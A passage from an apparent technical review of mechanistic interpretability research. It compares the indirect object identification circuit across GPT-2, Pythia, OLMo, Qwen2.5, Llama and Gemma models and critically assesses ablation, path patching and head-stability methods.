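Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. GPT-2 small's induction and S-inhibition heads fall in this range and its name movers come just after it, so much of the IOI circuit is in the layers where individual heads are hardest to match.

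When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, stability rose slightly, and the best match for most heads was still at a similar depth. Longer prompts made the matches much worse. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads more stable in the deeper models and barely affected prediction quality. Weight decay of this kind is standard for large models, so the AdamW results are probably more relevant.

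The score is an imperfect measure of whether two heads are the same. Several heads can share one match, so a head with a common attention pattern is easy to match. Bali and colleagues report that heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer, while those in the middle layers are more distinctive. Part of the dip in the middle may therefore reflect how unusual these heads are rather than how much they change between runs. The score also does not measure what a head writes, so a name mover and a negative head that attend to the same name would count as a good match.

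Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than the stable ones, though the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream looked more stable than the heads that write to it, but they measured its stability with a different similarity score, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

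In Trott's comparison of previous-token heads, the strongest heads in Pythia-14M, which has six layers, tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. He suggests that training may be able to settle in more than one place. The timing varied far less. The strength of previous-token attention over the course of training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads attended more strongly to the previous token.

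### A toy model that needs only two heads

The retrained GPT-2 models have the same architecture and learned from general text, so we might expect them all to solve IOI in roughly the same way. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained very small transformers only on a symbolic version of the task, and these models learned a much shorter solution. The paper has a single author and comes from a student workshop, but its models are small enough to analyse almost completely.

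Each sequence contains two different names, a repeat of one of them, and then a marker, after which the model must give the name that was not repeated. For "John Mary John" the answer is "Mary", and for "John Mary Mary" it is "John". With six names there are 60 possible sequences, and the models saw all of them in every training step. The models have no MLPs or normalisation.

A model with one layer and one head fails. It gives each of the two names a probability of about 0.5, and some simple algebra shows why it can't do better by copying names. In a one-layer model, how strongly the head attends to a position depends only on the name there and on the position itself. Let $w_1$ be its weight on "John" in first place and $w_2$ its weight on "Mary" in second place. The third name gets a weight of $w_J$ if it is "John" and $w_M$ if it is "Mary". A head that copies names needs

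$$w_2 > w_1 + w_J \quad \text{for "John Mary John"},$$
$$w_1 > w_2 + w_M \quad \text{for "John Mary Mary"}.$$

All the weights are positive, so these conditions contradict each other. A head that subtracts names could rank the two names in the sequence correctly, but it would push both below the four names that don't appear.

With two heads in the same layer, and no more parameters than before, the model gets every sequence right. The first head attends to the first two names and raises both scores. The second head provides the contrast between them, by raising the right name relative to the repeated one. For "John Mary John", the heads' outputs are roughly

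$$(\text{Mary} + \text{John}) + (\text{Mary} - \text{John}) = 2\,\text{Mary}.$$

To see how much the heads rely on position, Adhikari gave all the names the same vector. The first head's attention hardly changed, and the second attended mainly to the third name, which is always the repeated one. With the real names, the second head also attends to the name that isn't repeated. This can be true only on average over many names, because for a given pair in a given order, the third name doesn't change the ratio of attention between the first two positions. The two heads' roles also partly overlap, since the second head's output contains some of the sum.

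GPT-2 small uses a chain of heads in successive layers, from duplicate detection through S-inhibition to the name movers. The toy model has only one layer, so it can't form such a chain. It lowers the repeated name's score directly, which is closer to what the negative head in GPT-2 medium does than to what an S-inhibition head does.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated because those models have to do many tasks at once. But the toy task is also easier, because the repeated name is always in third place and the model can subtract whatever is there without checking that it occurred before. GPT-2 small has to find the repetition in sentences of varying length and wording. Adhikari didn't test at what point two heads would stop being enough.

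Small changes to the toy model also change its mechanism. Without position information, the two-head model reaches only about 70% accuracy, and its heads have similar attention patterns instead of specialising. In a model with two layers and one head in each, the second head learns to depend on the first. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%, removing it from the values by 93%, and removing it from the keys by 27%. (The abstract attributes the effect mainly to queries and keys, but the drops are largest for queries and values.) The two-layer model is more like GPT-2 small, where S-inhibition heads also work by changing the queries of later heads.

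### What a mismatch between families can mean

Some differences between families are too small to be evidence of an effect of design. If a Llama model needs one more head than a GPT-2 model for the same task, or has the corresponding head a layer earlier, retraining either model might produce a difference of that size. The same applies to weak matches between individual heads in the middle layers.

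GPT-2 small is also a risky standard for comparison. It spreads its signal at the final word over more heads than any of the five retrained models does, so another family could differ from GPT-2 small and still resemble most models with GPT-2 small's architecture. A better comparison would use several training runs of each family, but most developers of large models release only one.

There is hardly any baseline for the stricter levels of correspondence. None of these studies used path patching to trace the whole IOI circuit in retrained models, so they don't show how often the connections between heads change with the seed. Xu found that removing previous-token heads had very different effects on accuracy in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, but compared only one run of each model. Chance variation still seems unlikely to account for a gap that large.

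Agreement between families is easier to interpret, because a mechanism shared by two models with different seeds, training data and designs is probably not an accident of one training run. However, the toy models suggest that agreement may depend on the models having learned from similarly varied text.

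## Indirect object identification in other model families

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium have the same design and were trained on the same kind of text, so it isn't very surprising that they share a circuit. Pythia, a model family from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is a harder test because it was trained on different text and its attention heads handle positions differently. OLMo, OLMoE, Qwen2.5 and Llama differ from GPT-2 even more. The studies that compare these families cover several models at once by using faster methods than Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, but these methods sometimes give conflicting results.

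### The three steps of the circuit in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues first searched for circuits automatically, using 70 IOI sentences and Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They treated each connection between two components as an edge and estimated how much the model's performance would change if that edge carried its value from the role-reversed sentence. Their method, edge attribution, computes these estimates from gradients in a fixed number of passes through the model, whereas patching the edges one at a time would take a separate run for each. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that kept 80% of the model's performance.

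This search produces a list of edges but doesn't show what the components do. The researchers therefore also used path patching, working backwards from the answer as in the original study. They measured three connections:

1. from name-mover and copy suppression heads to the logits
2. from S-inhibition heads to the name movers
3. from induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads

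Copy suppression heads lower the score of a token that is already strongly predicted and appears earlier in the text. In Pythia, they help with IOI because the token they suppress is mostly the repeated name.

For each connection, the researchers calculated what share of the total effect came from heads of the expected types. If $e_h$ is the effect of head $h$ on the next step and $T$ is the set of heads that passed the tests for those types, the score is

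$$\frac{\sum_{h \in T} |e_h|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |e_h|}.$$

Suppose three heads affect the logits by 2, 1 and 1, and only the first two behave like name movers. The score is then 3 out of 4, or 75%.

The first connection scored above 70% and the other two generally scored above 50%, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores also stayed fairly level during training, even when individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, for example, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, with no dramatic change in the scores.

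Some of the tests for the expected types were loose, which limits how much this shows. A head could count as a name mover with a copy score of just over 10% if ablating it also lowered the logit difference. In GPT-2 small, the main name movers score above 95%, and an average head may score between 10% and 20%. At the third step, a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, although the researchers also checked the attention patterns by eye.

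Another limitation of the tests is that they recognise only known types of head. If a Pythia model used a new kind of head for IOI, the researchers would have left it unclassified, but its effect would still have counted in the denominator and lowered the score. A completely different algorithm would therefore probably have produced a low score. The models could still use something new alongside the known circuit, since unclassified heads accounted for up to 30% of the effect at the first step and up to about half at the others.

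The test for S-inhibition heads was stricter. The researchers removed a head's information about the position of the repeated name but kept its information about which name it was. A head passed if this lowered the logit difference and made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to "John". Some heads in Pythia passed, so Pythia's S-inhibition heads signal the position of the repeated name even though the model uses rotary positions. This fits the earlier evidence that the signal in GPT-2 small encodes the distance between the two "John"s.

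Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters seem to carry out the same main steps in the same order as GPT-2 small. This is evidence of a shared algorithm, though less detailed than the evidence for GPT-2 small.

Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models do. The small model therefore seems to detect the repetition through induction alone.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the IOI circuit was 0.72, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that in larger models more heads share the same role. But this correlation is weak evidence. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, doesn't learn the task. The averages also include checkpoints from early in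 training, when the models can't yet do IOI and the circuits found in them mean little.

The researchers tested only the behaviour of the 6.9B and 12B models. Both models learn IOI, but more slowly than the mid-sized ones, at about the pace of Pythia-160M. These results don't show whether the circuit is also present in models with more than 2.8 billion parameters.

### Removing heads chosen by where they attend

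Xu took a more direct approach, removing each type of head and measuring how much worse the model became. The experiment compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on 500 prompts with the standard wording. Every word was a single token in all three models, so differences in how they split text couldn't affect the results.

For each type of head in the published circuit, Xu used a screen, a rule that selects heads by their attention pattern. The screens for previous-token and induction heads look for the patterns that define those heads on any text. The other two screens apply to the IOI sentence itself. Let $a(\cdot)$ be a head's attention from the final "to". The name-mover screen takes the five heads with the highest value of

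$$\frac{a(\text{Mary})}{\max\big(a(\text{John}_1),\, a(\text{John}_2)\big)}.$$

The S-inhibition screen filters for heads that give at least a tenth of their attention to one of the "John"s and at least twice as much to that "John" as to "Mary". It then selects the five that attend to "John" most.

Xu replaced the selected heads' outputs with their averages over the prompts and measured the change in accuracy, which is how often the right name ranks first among all possible next words. For the two IOI screens, Xu also removed ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

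| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover pattern | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition pattern | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

Previous-token heads matter most in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo, and name movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that circuits don't transfer between models at this scale, and that researchers should work out each model's circuit from scratch.

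The random sets show which of these effects are reliable. The S-inhibition results for Pythia and OLMo and the name-mover result for OLMoE are well outside the range that random removals produced. The name-mover result for OLMo is not well outside that range, because the random sets varied by about 9 points around their average. The largest effect in the table, the 82-point drop, has no equivalent set of ten random controls.

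Accuracy is also a misleading measure for OLMoE. The model scores "Mary" higher than "John" on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% of prompts another word scores higher than both names. Its accuracy rose by 26 points without the previous-token heads, but this may be only because those other words became less likely, which would not show how the model chooses between the names.

Removing the S-inhibition heads had the opposite effect in OLMoE. Accuracy hardly changed, but the logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95, so by this measure the model lost about three quarters of its preference for the right name. Heads that attend to the repeated name therefore matter in all three models, which are more alike than they appear from accuracy alone.

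Xu supports the wider conclusion with three other tasks, including comparing years and continuing a series. Xu notes that none of the twelve combinations of task and model share both the main type of head and a similar effect size. This standard is easy to fail, because two models could rely on the same type of head to different degrees and still count as a mismatch.

### How both methods can be right about Pythia

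Pythia 1B falls within the range of sizes that Tigges and colleagues studied. In their results, name movers and copy suppression heads account for most of the direct effect on the answer. In Xu's results, the model does slightly better without the heads that attend like name movers. The two studies measured different things, so these findings do not necessarily contradict each other.

In path patching, researchers change one head's output and hold the other attention heads at the values they had on the original sentence, so none of them can compensate. Ablation lets every later component respond. In GPT-2 small, removing all three main name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The name movers would look almost unnecessary in an ablation test, even in the model where researchers first described them.

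Pythia 1B shows signs of the same compensation. Removing the heads with the name-mover pattern raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing those with the S-inhibition pattern lowered it by 33. If the two effects added up, removing both groups would lower accuracy by 26 points. It lowered accuracy by 53, and the logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model now gave "John" a slightly higher logit. Xu interprets this as a redundant route in the later layers. We would also expect this result if the two groups belong to the same circuit and each partly makes up for the loss of the other.

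Another problem is that a screen based on attention could select negative heads along with name movers. The effects of removing both would then partly cancel.

The S-inhibition screen is similarly ambiguous. A head that attends from "to" to "John" might redirect the name movers, as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small do, or it might lower the score of "John" directly, like the negative head in GPT-2 medium. Xu describes the heads in OLMo as lowering the repeated name's score, which sounds more like a negative head. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to patch the path from these heads to the name movers' queries and compare the effect with that of patching the direct path to the logits.

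The previous-token heads are harder to explain. Tigges and colleagues measured three steps back from the answer, but in the published circuit these heads come one step earlier, where they feed the induction heads. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how much Pythia depends on the previous-token heads, and an 82-point drop wouldn't contradict those results.

But if previous-token heads mattered because of the induction heads, removing the induction heads should also hurt performance, and the drop was only 1 point. Duplicate-token heads might have compensated for the missing induction heads, but then they should have compensated for the missing previous-token heads too. The screen may have missed some induction heads, since only three heads in Pythia 1B pass its strict cutoff. Otherwise, the previous-token heads must affect the answer by some route that isn't in the GPT-2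 circuit.

Removing these heads may still damage the model generally, since they are in layers 1 to 7. Some other results are evidence against this. Removing the same heads left Pythia's accuracy at completing a date unchanged, and lowered its accuracy by about 6 points on a task where it must recall which of two people lives in which city. The date prompts are very similar to one another, so replacing a head's output with its average may remove little that the model needs for them. The cities task is a better comparison, though Pythia gets only 49% right on it even with the heads intact.

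The path-based results are better evidence about the algorithm because they test connections, while the ablations are better evidence about what each model needs. Xu's experiment gives a good reason not to assume that the most important heads in one model will be the most important in another. But it doesn't show that the three models use three different algorithms, since it doesn't test how the selected heads connect.

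### The GPT-2 model that couldn't do the task

Running the four screens on GPT-2 small would have tested them on a model whose heads have known roles. Xu didn't do this because the "GPT-2 124M" in the study ranked the right name first on only 13% of prompts. It ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 57%, compared with more than 99% in Wang and colleagues' study.

The prompts are unlikely to be the reason, because they use the same basic sentence as the original study and the three larger models almost always score the correct name above the other one. Pythia-160M learns the task, so size isn't the reason either.

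More likely, this was a different model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the first paper in the same series, lists its "GPT-2 124M" as a model trained on the FineWeb-10B dataset with nanoGPT, an open-source program for building GPT-2-style models. That model has GPT-2 small's architecture but not OpenAI's weights. If the IOI experiment used it too, as it probably did, its result is not evidence about the GPT-2 small that other researchers studied.

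The model may also have had too little training. The dataset's name refers to 10 billion tokens, whereas Pythia models were trained on 300 billion. According to Tigges and colleagues, name movers appear in Pythia after 2 to 8 billion tokens, so a model that stopped at around 10 billion might have only begun to learn the task.

This removes the stated reason for leaving GPT-2 small out of the comparison. With OpenAI's weights, researchers could check the four screens against 26 heads whose roles have already been tested in detail. Until someone runs that check, we don't know how often the screens select the right heads.

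### One head in Qwen2.5, or seven?

In the single-author preprint *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that attention design matters more than model size in how circuits vary between families. Pythia gives every head its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share them. Venkatesh argues that this sharing concentrates a circuit in fewer places and so makes large models easier to study.

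The experiment scored every head in six models by removing it and measuring the fall in the logit difference on 20 IOI sentences. It then removed the highest-scoring heads one after another until the logit difference on 500 sentences had fallen by 80%. The last column of the table, which follows from the models' designs, gives the number of attention heads that lose their values in a single removal.

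| Model | Logit difference before removal | Layer of top head | Removals for 80% damage | Attention heads per removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Removing one head was enough in every Qwen model, while Pythia models needed two to five removed. In the two smaller Qwen models, the logit difference became negative, meaning they preferred the wrong name.

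But the "one head" in Qwen is a set of keys and values shared by several heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 attention heads and two shared sets per layer, so removing one set disables six heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, it disables seven of 28. Venkatesh acknowledges that a single removal affects a whole group of heads and treats this as the reason the circuit is concentrated. The five top-scoring "heads" in each Qwen model all belong to one group, as we'd expect if the experiment removed the same shared set each time.

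Counting attention heads makes the comparison look quite different. Pythia-1.4B loses 80% of its logit difference when two of its 384 heads (0.5%) are removed, while the same loss in Qwen2.5-1.5B takes six of 336 (1.8%). In the largest pair, the shares are 0.3% for Pythia and 0.9% for Qwen. Qwen's share is smaller than Pythia's only in the smallest pair.

The induction results have a similar problem. The two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28 removals and the Qwen models needed two to six, but six removals in Qwen could disable as many as 42 heads. The contrast is larger for recalling facts, such as the capital of France. Each Qwen model needed only one removal, while Pythia-160M needed 135. But Pythia-6.9B needed only four when the test used the facts that the model could recall.

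It may still make sense to treat a group as one unit, because its heads read the same values and may work together. But the paper doesn't establish this, nor does it establish that grouped-query attention is the cause. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods. Venkatesh notes that a proper test would need matched models trained with and without shared keys and values.

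The very small logit differences in the table raise another doubt. Pythia-1.4B has a difference of 0.41, which makes the right name only 1.5 times as probable as the wrong one. Xu measured 4.00 in the slightly smaller Pythia-1B, which makes the right name about 55 times as probable. The sentences come from a public collection and closely follow the original study's wording, so wording alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

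There are at least two possible technical causes. First, the sentences in the collection already end with the right name. Venkatesh describes a prompt that stops before the name, but if the code left the name in, the experiment measured what the model predicts after the answer. Second, these models use different tokens for "Mary" with and without a space in front, and only the version with a space fits after "to". If the experiment compared the versions without a space, the difference could be small even in a model that does the task well. Neither explanation is confirmed.

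Small starting logit differences make the circuits look more fragile, because damage is measured as a percentage. In Pythia-1.4B, a change of 0.33 counts as 80% damage, whereas in GPT-2 small it would be about 9% of the logit difference.

### Early heads that many tasks depend on

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical group is in layer 0, the first layer. Heads there can read only the tokens and their positions, because no earlier head has added anything to the residual stream. They could still help with IOI by detecting the second "John", as duplicate-token heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 small do. Later components would then have to use that information to select "Mary", so the first layer cannot contain the whole circuit.

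A simpler explanation is that removing this group damages almost everything the model does. Venkatesh's own results on factual recall suggest this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the same group lowered accuracy on factual questions to 1.7%. In Qwen2.5-7B, too, the top heads for the two tasks belong to the same group. Recalling a capital city has little to do with working out which of two names occurred twice, so a component that both tasks need probably does something more basic.

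Removing a random head from the middle of the network, as a control, did no damage. This shows that the model can lose some heads safely, but not that the layer-0 group is specific to IOI. A better control would measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, provide independent evidence about such heads. (This is a different Xu.) They wanted to find the heads that a model needs for a particular ability, such as arithmetic or writing code, without testing each head separately. They switched off many random sets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy each time. If the effects of the heads roughly add up, the results follow

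$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ lists the accuracies, $\Phi$ records which heads were off in each run, and $x$ contains the unknown effect of each head. $\beta_0$ is the normal accuracy, and $\varepsilon$ covers noise and interactions between heads. The method assumes that only a few heads matter much, so it looks for a solution in which most values of $x$ are zero. This took as few as 100 runs in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

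Most of the heads Bair and colleagues found were fairly specific. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off five of them lowered accuracy on school maths problems by about 60 percentage points and on general language tests by only 1. But the search also repeatedly returned a few heads that affected many abilities at once, which they call universal heads. These appeared in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models they studied, always in the first two layers.

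Losing one of these heads can severely damage a model's performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off head 1.29 lowered accuracy by 81 points on maths, 63 on code and 38 on general language tests. On maths problems, the model repeated a sentence from its reasoning, and on one set of coding problems it answered every question with a function that checks whether a number is prime. An experimenter who tested only one task could easily mistake this head for the centre of that task's circuit.

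One universal head in Qwen2.5-7B is head 0.3, which is in the same group as Venkatesh's top heads for IOI. Switching it off lowered accuracy by 40.5 points on maths and 43.5 on code. The effect on general language tests was much smaller, at 5.1 points, and the model did better without the head on a combined measure of swearing and rhyming. Switching off this head alone therefore doesn't break the whole model, but the IOI experiment also disabled six other heads, which probably did more harm.

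The general-damage explanation therefore seems more likely than a one-head IOI circuit for Qwen2.5-7B, and probably for the 1.5B model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Bair and colleagues didn't test IOI or the 1.5B model. The explanation also doesn't fit Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the critical group for IOI is in the last layer and the top head for factual recall is in layer 4. The last-layer group might contain name movers, but nobody has traced what feeds into it.

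Venkatesh's ablation set the values to zero. Replacing them with their average over sentences with unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did, could help to settle the question because it would remove only the information about which name occurred twice. If the model then still preferred "Mary", the group's role would be general.

### Llama and Gemma

None of these studies traces the IOI circuit through the heads of a Llama or Gemma model. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* found a core in each family, but this evidence is coarser because it doesn't identify any heads.

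The lack of labelled heads also limits other research. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which studies how heads compensate for one another, used the published roles of the IOI heads in GPT-2 small. Its comparisons across models, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, used induction instead, because induction heads can be found with the usual test on repeated random tokens. That test doesn't show which heads select a name.

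Grouped-query attention would make some parts of the circuit easier to trace in Llama than others, because each head has its own queries but shares keys and values with the rest of its group. S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, so a researcher could test that connection one head at a time. The signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads reaches the S-inhibition heads through their values, so patching it would affect a whole group.

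## The indirect object circuit on altered sentences

Most comparisons of the IOI circuit between models use one kind of sentence, in which one name occurs twice and the other once. If a model uses different components when the wording changes, a circuit traced on this kind of sentence explains only part of how the model does the task. Two models could then have matching circuits on one wording but not on another.

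### A sentence in which both names recur

If GPT-2 small solves IOI by dropping any name that occurs twice, as Wang and colleagues proposed, it should fail when both names recur. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on sentences of this kind, such as

After John and Mary went to the store, Mary looked tired. John gave a drink to

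The right answer is still "Mary", because John is giving the drink. But the names now appear in the order John, Mary, Mary, John. Each occurs twice, so the model would drop both and have no name left to output.

The heads should have the same problem. The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "Mary" to the first and from the second "John" to the first, and record that both names are repeated. The S-inhibition heads at the final "to" then have two repeated names to attend to. If they attended equally to both, they would reduce the name movers' attention to both, and the model would not clearly favor either name.

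The researchers call this a DoubleIO sentence. A TripleIO sentence mentions Mary one more time ("Mary sat on a bench"). They measured the average logit difference on 200 sentences of each type, for both the full model and the original circuit with everything else ablated.

| Sentence type | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
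| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", though by a smaller margin. A logit difference of 2.12 makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John", with 89% of their combined probability. Nainani and colleagues take this to mean that the model ranks the right name higher about 89% of the time, but an average logit difference doesn't determine how often that happens.

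Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured GPT-2 small's accuracy directly on similar sentences. The model got 68.4% of them right, compared with about 99% of standard sentences. Its accuracy probably depends on the wording of the extra clause.

The circuit did better than the model it came from. Nainani and colleagues describe its accuracy as near-perfect but give no percentage.

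### Why the circuit did better than the model

Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies token positions as well as heads. It includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", because no other name recurs in a standard sentence. When researchers test the circuit on a DoubleIO sentence, they replace everything outside the circuit with averages, including these heads' outputs at the second "Mary". This removes the information that "Mary" occurred twice, so the circuit runs as if only "John" had recurred and gives the right answer.

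Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after their label for the second "John". It is an artefact of the test, because the full model detects both repetitions. For example, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the ablated circuit.

Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. Nainani and colleagues suggest this is how GPT-2 small still gets many of these sentences right.

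They then used path patching to trace new circuits for the altered sentences. The same 26 heads mattered, and no other head had a large enough effect to include. The DoubleIO circuit needed ten more connections than the original, which carry information from the second "Mary" into the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. The TripleIO circuit needed twenty more than the original. The original connections make up 92% of those in the DoubleIO circuit and 85% of those in the TripleIO circuit.

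These percentages may overstate the similarity. The researchers built the new circuits by adding connections to the old one, so an old connection that the model doesn't use on the new sentences would still count as shared. The new circuits also recover only 77% to 79% of the model's logit difference, a smaller share than the original circuit recovers on standard sentences. The evidence that GPT-2 small reuses the same heads is still good, since path patching tested every head in the model.

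The order of the names also mattered. On DoubleIO sentences, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when "Mary" came first and 1.20 when "John" did. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to previous-token head 2.2, which attends about twice as strongly to whichever name comes first. But if the head attends more to "Mary", the later heads should detect more easily that "Mary" recurs and should then suppress the right answer more, so something else probably explains the effect.

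A small independent test from August 2026 made a milder change and used a closer control. The experimenter put the second "Mary" in a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", and compared each sentence with a control that used a name such as "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%, and the logit difference fell by 0.23. The duplicate-token heads still detected the extra "Mary" and put more than half of their attention on the first one, but most of the S-inhibition heads' attention stayed on the second "John".

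Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to suppress it, and Wang and colleagues' summary of the algorithm leaves out how the model chooses between two repeated names. The August test involved no ablation or patching, so it doesn't show what determines the choice. In both experiments "John" is the more recent repetition and also the subject of the last clause, and the S-inhibition heads could depend on either property.

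### One task, several circuits

Rai and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on a wider range of altered sentences. They wrote seven versions of IOI, including a passive version, one with three people, and one that replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For each version, they automatically found a circuit by keeping the top-scoring 5% of the model's edges, then checked whether it was still faithful on a related version.

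There were 21 such comparisons, seven in each model. In three comparisons, each circuit also worked on the other version. In 14, only one of the two did, and in four, including at least one in each model, neither did. Any loss of faithfulness larger than the sampling noise counted as a failure, so a circuit could fail and still explain much of the model's behaviour on the other version.

Mixing several wordings in one dataset doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues showed this with an extreme case in Llama, mixing addition problems with a task about which object is in which box. Their method found a single circuit with faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks need different edges. High faithfulness on a mixed dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model processes all the sentences the same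 way.

IOI datasets usually mix sentences where the answer comes first with ones where it comes second. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each sentence to see whether the mixing matters. For every head that attends to a token, the method looks for the earlier components that cause that attention and the direction in the residual stream that carries each component's signal.

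In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order. Name-mover head 9.9 was important in both but received very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attends to that mark. When the correct name comes first, this cue would point to the wrong name, and the head instead relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

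In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". Averaging circuits over many sentences would therefore combine two variants in GPT-2 small and more in Pythia, which makes any mismatch between the two averages harder to interpret.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the groups. A language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 50% in Pythia-160M had descriptions that passed a statistical test. Franco and colleagues call these interpretations suggestive. By their similarity measure, two circuits differ even if the same heads communicate but along different directions, a finer distinction than most studies make.

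A similar pattern appeared across languages. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components for IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also finds that different templates for one task trigger different circuits. It concludes that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible because the number of possible templates is effectively unlimited.

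But circuits for the same wording also differ somewhat when they come from different samples of prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures this variation for prompts that ask a model to rate text. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for the original and reworded instructions shared 74.9% of their edges. Circuits from two halves of the same dataset shared only 65–70%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than resampling did. This test changed only the wording of an instruction, whereas DoubleIO changes which names recur. A circuit probably changes more when the new wording alters the information the model must use.

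### Consistency and specificity

Circuits can also differ between examples that share a template. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were IOI, addition, true-or-false logic, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of school science questions.

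For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of the model's heads and MLP blocks as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained every component that appeared in at least half of the examples. They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit $C_i$ that also belongs to the task's circuit $S$:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

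If an example's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 87.5%. The median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6%, so most components recurred from one example to the next.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and recorded the loss of accuracy on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss on task $A$ from ablating the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

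$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

The average gap was only 0.7 percentage points. Ablating the addition circuit, for example, damaged IOI about as much as ablating the IOI circuit did. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

The likely reason is that these circuits contain many MLP blocks. The effect is strongest in the two Gemma models, which each have 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. An example's circuit can contain at most 24 components, and over 90% of the components in the task circuits were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain nearly all of the same 26 blocks must overlap, which also makes the high consistency less informative, at least for Gemma.

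In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and the other three were attention heads. Head 4.10 sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that have nothing useful to attend to. Head 9.21 divides its attention between that marker and the prompt. Head 15.18 attends mainly to the tokens that matter for the task, with 47% of its attention on the names in IOI and 34% on the digits in the addition task.

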